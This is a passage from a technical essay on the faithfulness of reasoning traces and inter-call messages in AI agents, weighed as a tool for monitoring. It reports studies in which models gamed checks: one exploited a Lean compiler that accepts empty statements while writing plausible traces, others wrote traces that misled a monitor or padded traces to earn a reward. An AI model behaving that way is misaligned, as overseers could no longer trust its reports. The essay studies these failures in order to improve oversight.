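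Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but argue that monitoring them is still worthwhile, because models often write things like "Let's hack" before they misbehave. An incriminating remark is a good reason to investigate, but they acknowledge that an innocent-looking trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats omission as the most urgent problem for monitoring, since no monitor can find information that isn't in the trace. It reports that training can make traces more informative, but does not establish how well the gains would last through further training.

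The gap between the two sides has narrowed. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues require a trace to include only the critical causes, and they distinguish failures by how much of the trace a reader can still use. They call a trace that omits the influence of a hint "actively misleading". They are less critical of a trace in which the model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the correction. The answer is right despite the error in the written reasoning, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model.

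They also reply to Zaman and Srivastava that even if tests with hints overstate the problem, any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That standard is too strict for a monitor, which can be useful without catching everything, but it is about right for someone who wants to use a trace as a causal model. Omitting one cause that acts on both a step and the decision is enough to make the model's predictions wrong, so it is reasonable to require that the trace include every cause of that kind, though not every influence.

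### The counterexamples by the condition they break

A trace can fail in ways other than omission. The table groups the main counterexamples by the condition they break, though some belong in more than one group. For example, an unmentioned hint that affects the answer directly is both a missing cause and a bypass.

| Condition broken | Counterexample | Source | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
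| Missing cause | A hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it | Dhoot and colleagues | Add or remove the hint |
| Missing cause | The order of two names changes the answer | Arcuschin and colleagues | Reverse the question |
| Missing cause | A candidate's name changes which considerations come up | Macar and colleagues | Change only the name |
| Bypass | The choice of tool is the same before any reasoning | Datta and colleagues | Ask for the decision first |
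| Bypass | A program's predicted output ignores an edit to the written steps | Somov and colleagues | Edit a step and compare the result with the prediction |
| Inert step | Remarks about survival hardly affect blackmail | Macar and colleagues | Remove the idea until it stays away |
| Inert step | A check of the problem setup leaves the chance of the final answer unchanged | Du and colleagues | Continue many times from before and after the step |
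| Unshared meaning | Every written number is 10 too high | Levy and colleagues | Predict the next number from the ordinary reading |
| Unshared meaning | Traces from other mazes help a model find the right path | Valmeekam and colleagues | Check the steps against the maze |
| Unshared meaning | Readers pick the wrong sentence as the one that mattered | Levy and colleagues | Delete each sentence and compare the effect with the readers' choice |

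## Judge an agent made of many model calls

Most of the tests so far examine one trace, or one note passed between two calls. A working agent may chain dozens of calls, and nobody can test every combination of messages that might pass between them. Testing each call separately and combining the results would be much easier, but whether that works depends on how the calls connect.

### When correct parts make a correct whole

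Let c₁ and c₂ be what the two calls of the invoice agent do, and h₁ and h₂ what the clerk thinks they do. Three reading rules, τ₀, τ₁ and τ₂, translate the invoice, the note and the decision into the clerk's terms. Each call matches the clerk's model if

τ₁(c₁(x)) = h₁(τ₀(x)) for every invoice x

τ₂(c₂(y)) = h₂(τ₁(y)) for every note y

The note that call 1 writes is one of the possible notes, so c₁(x) can take the place of y in the second line:

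τ₂(c₂(c₁(x))) = h₂(τ₁(c₁(x))) = h₂(h₁(τ₀(x)))

The whole agent therefore matches the clerk's model too, and the same argument works for any number of calls in a row.

The argument needs the same τ₁ in both lines, and the second line must be true for every note that call 1 might write. Suppose call 2 follows the standing instruction when the amount is a whole number but holds any invoice whose amount has decimals. One tester checks call 1 and finds that it always reports the right amount, sometimes as "420" and sometimes as "420.00". Another tester checks call 2 with their own notes, which contain only whole numbers, and finds no mistakes. Both calls pass, but the agent fails whenever call 1 writes decimals. Testers should therefore check call 2 on notes that call 1 actually wrote.

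Lorenz and Tull prove when a correct model of a whole agent also matches it part by part, for agents whose steps are arranged in a more complicated way than a chain. If the agent is deterministic, one step in the model may influence another only through the steps that the model lists as the second step's direct causes. If the agent involves chance, the model must also not ignore any source that feeds two steps separately. A memory file that two calls read but the log omits would violate this second condition.

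### How errors combine

Real calls match a simple model only approximately, so it matters how their errors combine. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, measure error with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Imagine that somebody tosses a fair coin and shows you either a result from the agent or a result from the model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits that the result gives you about the coin, from 0 if you can't tell the two sources apart to 1 if you always can. The distance d is its square root for the worst possible input. For two stages in a row,

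d(whole agent, whole model) ≤ d(call 1, h₁) + d(call 2, h₂)

Rischel and Weichwald prove a similar result for repeated simplification. If an engineer reduces the agent to its notes and a manager reduces the notes to a few categories, the error of the manager's model is at most the sum of the two steps' errors.

With some measures, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors from each step. In the paper's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. When both are on their highest setting, removing the second one's influence from the model gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.22, and then removing the first one's influence gives another 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above the lowest value 39% of the time, and the final model only 0.01% of the time. With the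 Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

The bound is only useful for short chains. If the model predicts a definite result and a call does something else 2% of the time, the distance is about 0.10. After ten such calls, the bound reaches 1, the maximum, so it no longer rules anything out.

### Fifty steps

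Suppose the company extends its invoice agent to 50 steps, including checks of purchase orders, tax codes and bank details. Each step does what the clerk's model predicts with probability 0.98. If mismatches are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the whole chain matches the model in

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36% of runs. For the chain to match in 90% of runs, each step would have to match about 99.8% of the time.

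Mismatches are rarely independent in practice, because a strange invoice is likely to cause trouble at several steps. The average rate at each step is 2% in every row of this table:

| How the mismatches occur | Runs that match at every step |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 0% |
| Independently | 36% |
| At 11% of steps for a difficult tenth of invoices, and 1% for the rest | 54% |
| All in the same 2% of runs | 98% |

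The third row looks better than the second, but almost none of the difficult invoices get through all 50 steps as predicted. A company that cares most about unusual invoices should report the results for those invoices separately.

Error correction changes the result even more. Suppose each step after a mismatch has a probability r of returning the agent to the state the model predicts. After many steps, the chance that the agent is in the predicted state settles at r/(r + 0.02), which is 96% if r is 0.5 and 83% if r is 0.1. The final decision can therefore match the model in most runs, even though only 36% of runs match at every step.

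If a later call restores the right amount by rereading the invoice, the agent's decisions become more accurate, but the clerk's model then needs an arrow from the invoice to that call.

It takes about 1,500 runs without a mismatch to be reasonably sure that one step matches 99.8% of the time, so checking all 50 steps would take 75,000 runs. Running the whole agent 100 times gives its overall match rate to within about ten percentage points. It seems best to start with the whole agent, then test individual calls to find where it goes wrong.

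### Readable messages between calls

Some researchers hope that agents built from many model calls will be easier to understand than a single model trained to do the whole job. If each call does a small, understandable task and passes on its result in plain language, people can check the work at each step. Each call can also use a weaker model, which can do less hidden reasoning.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files as ordinary sentences. One example is Sam Moore, a character in a simulated town, who wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people for their votes. Anyone can open the files and read his plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are interpretable, although they concede that the language model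 that writes each plan is not. They compare the model to a person's neurons, which we also can't read.

Their claim that the agent's architecture enforces the role of each sentence is only half true. The program can guarantee that a call receives the sentence with the plan, but what the call does with it depends on the model. They also argue that a model could not pursue a hidden long-term plan by storing it in the agent's memory, because people would be able to read it there. But people might read the plan without understanding it, just as the layout agent's "420.00" was readable but meant nothing to the clerk.

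They dismiss the finding by Turpin and colleagues that models don't mention the biases that affect their answers, partly because, they argue, nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt. This reply now looks weak, because agents read emails, web pages and tool results written by other people, and Gema and colleagues found that traces omit cues more often when the cues arrive through a tool.

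A more serious objection is that training can make the messages less readable. If developers train the whole agent on its final results, they reward any message that helps the next call, whether or not a person would understand it. They may also find that one long call does better than ten short ones and drop the messages.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways training on outputs alone can make a trace less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking traces. And if a safe-looking trace makes a safe output more likely, training reinforces the trace along with the output. Two changes to training reduced the problem.

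The evidence is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make traces easier to monitor, although the gains were negligible when the tasks were too hard. The more monitorable models often paid less attention to the trace when writing the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the answer depended more on the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that leading models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

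These studies concern the reasoning of single models. Training all the calls together would probably put similar pressure on the messages between them, but that needs separate tests.

### Designs that make the answer depend on the text

Some designs use the program around the model to limit what each call can see or do. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested one such design, *factored decomposition*, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model first splits a question into subquestions. One test question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, and its subquestions could include how many members each band had. Separate calls answer the subquestions without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers. For comparison, they also had the model write and answer subquestions in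 a single call. They used an early Claude model and 1,200 questions from four sets.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

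Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since it appeared even within one call. Separate calls protected the model from bias, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, but with subquestions in one call, the bias did more harm than with ordinary reasoning. Using separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points. That removed most of the benefit of reasoning, because the model already got 79.7% right when it saw examples but wrote no reasoning.

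Factored decomposition leaves three steps opaque. The call that chooses the subquestions receives the original question, including any bias in it. Each subanswer comes from a call whose own working is hidden. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the last call also receives the original question, so it can ignore the subanswers. Their tests counted any change of answer as sensitivity, so they don't show that the last call combined the subanswers as a reader would expect.

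In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), one model selects statements from the context and another draws a conclusion from them. The selection model can output only the labels of existing statements, so it cannot invent facts. A third model, the halter, decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. The halter was almost always right on one dataset and right 88.8% of the time on another.

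The chain doesn't show why the selection model chose each statement. Suppose an invoice agent has three statements: the supplier is on the list, the amount is 420, and the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. If the selection model picks only the first two, the conclusion to pay follows from them, but the chain doesn't show why the model left out the change in bank details.

Other systems have a model translate the problem into a program, which a computer then runs. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes an early version by Lyu and colleagues, who proposed using Python or two more specialised languages. *Logic-LM* (2023) has the model translate logic puzzles for a *solver*, a program that applies fixed rules of inference. In these systems, anyone can inspect the step from program to answer by running the program again or changing one of its values.

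A program that misstates the problem gives an unreliable answer, but it is still an accurate record of how the computer got that answer. *Logic-LM* conflates the reliability of the answer with the accuracy of the record when it claims that a correct translation of the problem guarantees faithful reasoning. Even an accurate record can't show why the model wrote the program. For example, a model could decide in its activations to pay an invoice and then write a program whose only line outputs "pay".

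Newer systems still have this gap. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model rewrites its code after each error until the code runs or time is up. The paper describes the result as a rigorous formal proof, but code can run without errors and still represent the wrong problem.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They rewarded it only when the Lean compiler accepted the result. But the compiler accepts empty statements, such as one consisting only of "True". The model learned to exploit this while writing traces that read like a real attempt at the translation.

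### How much the surrounding program matters

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs of agents on scientific tasks, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. The agents combined three language models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that write the prompts, route tool calls and return the results. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance.

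The abstract attributes 41.4% to the base model, but the body of the paper gives that figure for reasoning ability, which Ríos-García and colleagues estimated from separate test questions in each field. The low figure for scaffolds also reflects the two they compared, which both run one model in a loop with tools. Neither splits the work into calls without access to each other's input. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a large effect from switching between two common loops, but the study didn't test designs like factored decomposition.

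The analysis of the traces is more worrying for people who rely on them. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. A reader who sees a measurement followed by a conclusion will naturally assume that the measurement led to the conclusion. However, a language model labelled these steps from the text, so the labels can't show whether the agent ignored the evidence or used it without saying so.

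They also put parts of earlier runs into an agent's history before it started. On routine tasks such as building a prediction model, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results, while steps from failed runs made little difference. On harder tasks, agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful run. This suggests that agents can recover from a poor start on routine work, which a calculation that assumes no recovery would miss. The experiment measured only success or failure, so it doesn't show whether the agents used the earlier steps as a reader would predict.

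The parts of an agent can also interfere with each other. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, a small Llama model with tools alone scored 32% higher than with all five components. For a larger Llama model, the best combination scored 19% higher than the full set, although that comparison used only one random seed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was close to zero.

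Most of the variation fitted a simple model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. But adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score and raised the larger one's by about the same amount. Liu measured performance, not faithfulness, so these results are not direct evidence about the traces. They do show that a component's effect can reverse when the model changes, which is another reason to repeat tests when a company replaces the model in its agent.

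### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could also train an agent to write traces that reveal more about its output. Anwar and colleagues give a model extra reward for this. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces and outputs. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average across all 16 traces:

reward = log P(output | its own trace) − log [average of P(output | trace k)]

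Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 traces is about 0.097, so the reward is log₂(0.8/0.097) ≈ 3 bits, before some rescaling. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero, because its own trace makes it no more likely than the others do.

Besides the Lean task, the experiments included programming problems that a model could pass with code that worked only for the visible tests, and mathematics problems whose checker accepted any negative number. A second model read the traces and tried to spot this kind of cheating.

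On the Lean and mathematics tasks, the traces became misleading even when training didn't penalise suspicious reasoning. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the traces more misleading on all three tasks. Adding the reward for informative traces kept the monitor accurate on the programming and mathematics problems, where the model either stopped cheating or never started. On the Lean task, the reward reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

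Another language model then scored the final traces from 0 to 4 for how easy they were to follow (legibility) and how completely they accounted for the answer (coverage).

| Training reward | Coverage, programming | Coverage, mathematics | Coverage, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative traces | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

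Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, even for the programming traces with a coverage of 0.81, which left out most of what mattered. Coverage can also be misleading. On mathematics, coverage was almost as high for the model that had learned to fool the monitor as for the one with the extra reward, presumably because a judge can mistake invented reasoning for a complete account.

A model might earn the extra reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and telling it how the reward worked. They found that it deliberately gamed the reward in only about 1% of cases. But when they told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded traces that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%.

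### Informative, sufficient and causal

Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can help a monitor only if it carries some information about the output beyond what the prompt gives, but that such information may not be enough. For example, suppose an agent outputs a decision and an email, and its trace reveals only whether the email will be formal. The trace carries information about the output but doesn't help a monitor predict the decision.

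A trace may be informative about a decision but far from sufficient. Suppose an agent pays a certain invoice in half of its runs. Without the trace, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will pay. If the trace lets the reader predict the decision with 90% accuracy, whether or not the agent pays, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The trace supplies 0.53 bits, but the rest of the decision still depends on something the reader can't see. The trace would be sufficient only if, once the reader knew its variables, no other details would improve the prediction.

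A trace can also predict a decision without causing it. A trace that always ends with "I will pay" before a payment predicts the decision perfectly, even if the model's activations determined that decision before the first word of the trace. Anwar and colleagues note that a justification written after the fact, or a trace that quotes the output, can also meet their condition.

The measure can also miss real causes. At temperature zero, the plain two-call agent writes essentially the same note and makes the same decision each time it sees a given invoice. Once the invoice is known, the note adds no information about the decision, so the reward would be zero. Yet the note is all that call 2 reads about the invoice, and changing 420 to 620 in the note would stop the payment.
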